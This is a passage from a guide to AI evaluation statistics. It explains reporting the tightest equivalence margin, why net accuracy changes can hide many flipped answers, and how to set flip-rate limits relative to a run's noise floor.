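Reporting the tightest margin within which two conditions are equivalent is a good alternative when nobody can agree on a margin, or when the evaluator is using someone else's data. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring by language models, compared 15 pairs of conditions and found three equivalent within 5 points and all 15 within 10. Its intervals are more informative because they give the tightest margin for each pair. One pair differed by 0.6 points (−3.6 to 4.7), so its tightest margin is 4.7 points. Another differed by 2.1 points (−2.0 to 6.2), which gives a margin of 6.2. A paired analysis might have narrowed these margins, since the study appears to have used the same 106 scenarios in every condition but applied a test for independent samples.

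The tightest margin describes the data, and an evaluator shouldn't present it as a test that the runs passed. Any two runs are equivalent within some margin, so calling them equivalent within 5.8 points after seeing an upper limit of 5.8 only restates the limit.

### Equivalent rates and equivalent verdicts

All of these tests assess the net change, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. In the scaffolding study, Gringras also gave the models 500 factual questions about AI as a control. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the results changed between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. If the 3,000 pairs of answers were independent, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy would run from about −2.5 to 0.9 points. The two configurations would therefore count as equivalent within a margin of 3 points, even though almost a third of the results had changed.

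A claim that two runs give the same verdict on each item needs its own limit on the flip rate. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable flip rate in advance and checks whether the upper end of a 90% interval is below it. In the 200-prompt example, 12 flips give a flip rate of 6% and a Wilson upper limit of 9.4%, so the evaluator could claim a flip rate below 10% but not below 8%. If newly unsafe responses are the main concern, the evaluator can set a separate limit for them. The example had nine such responses, or 4.5%, with an upper limit of 7.6%.

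The noise floor determines how strict a limit can be. If two runs of the same configuration differ on 6% of prompts, a new configuration is unlikely to pass a limit of 5%, and failing wouldn't show that anything had changed. For noisy configurations, the evaluator can instead limit how far disagreement exceeds the noise floor. A low excess shows that few prompts became much more or less likely to get an unsafe response. The same prompt may still get different verdicts on different runs, as it could under the original configuration.
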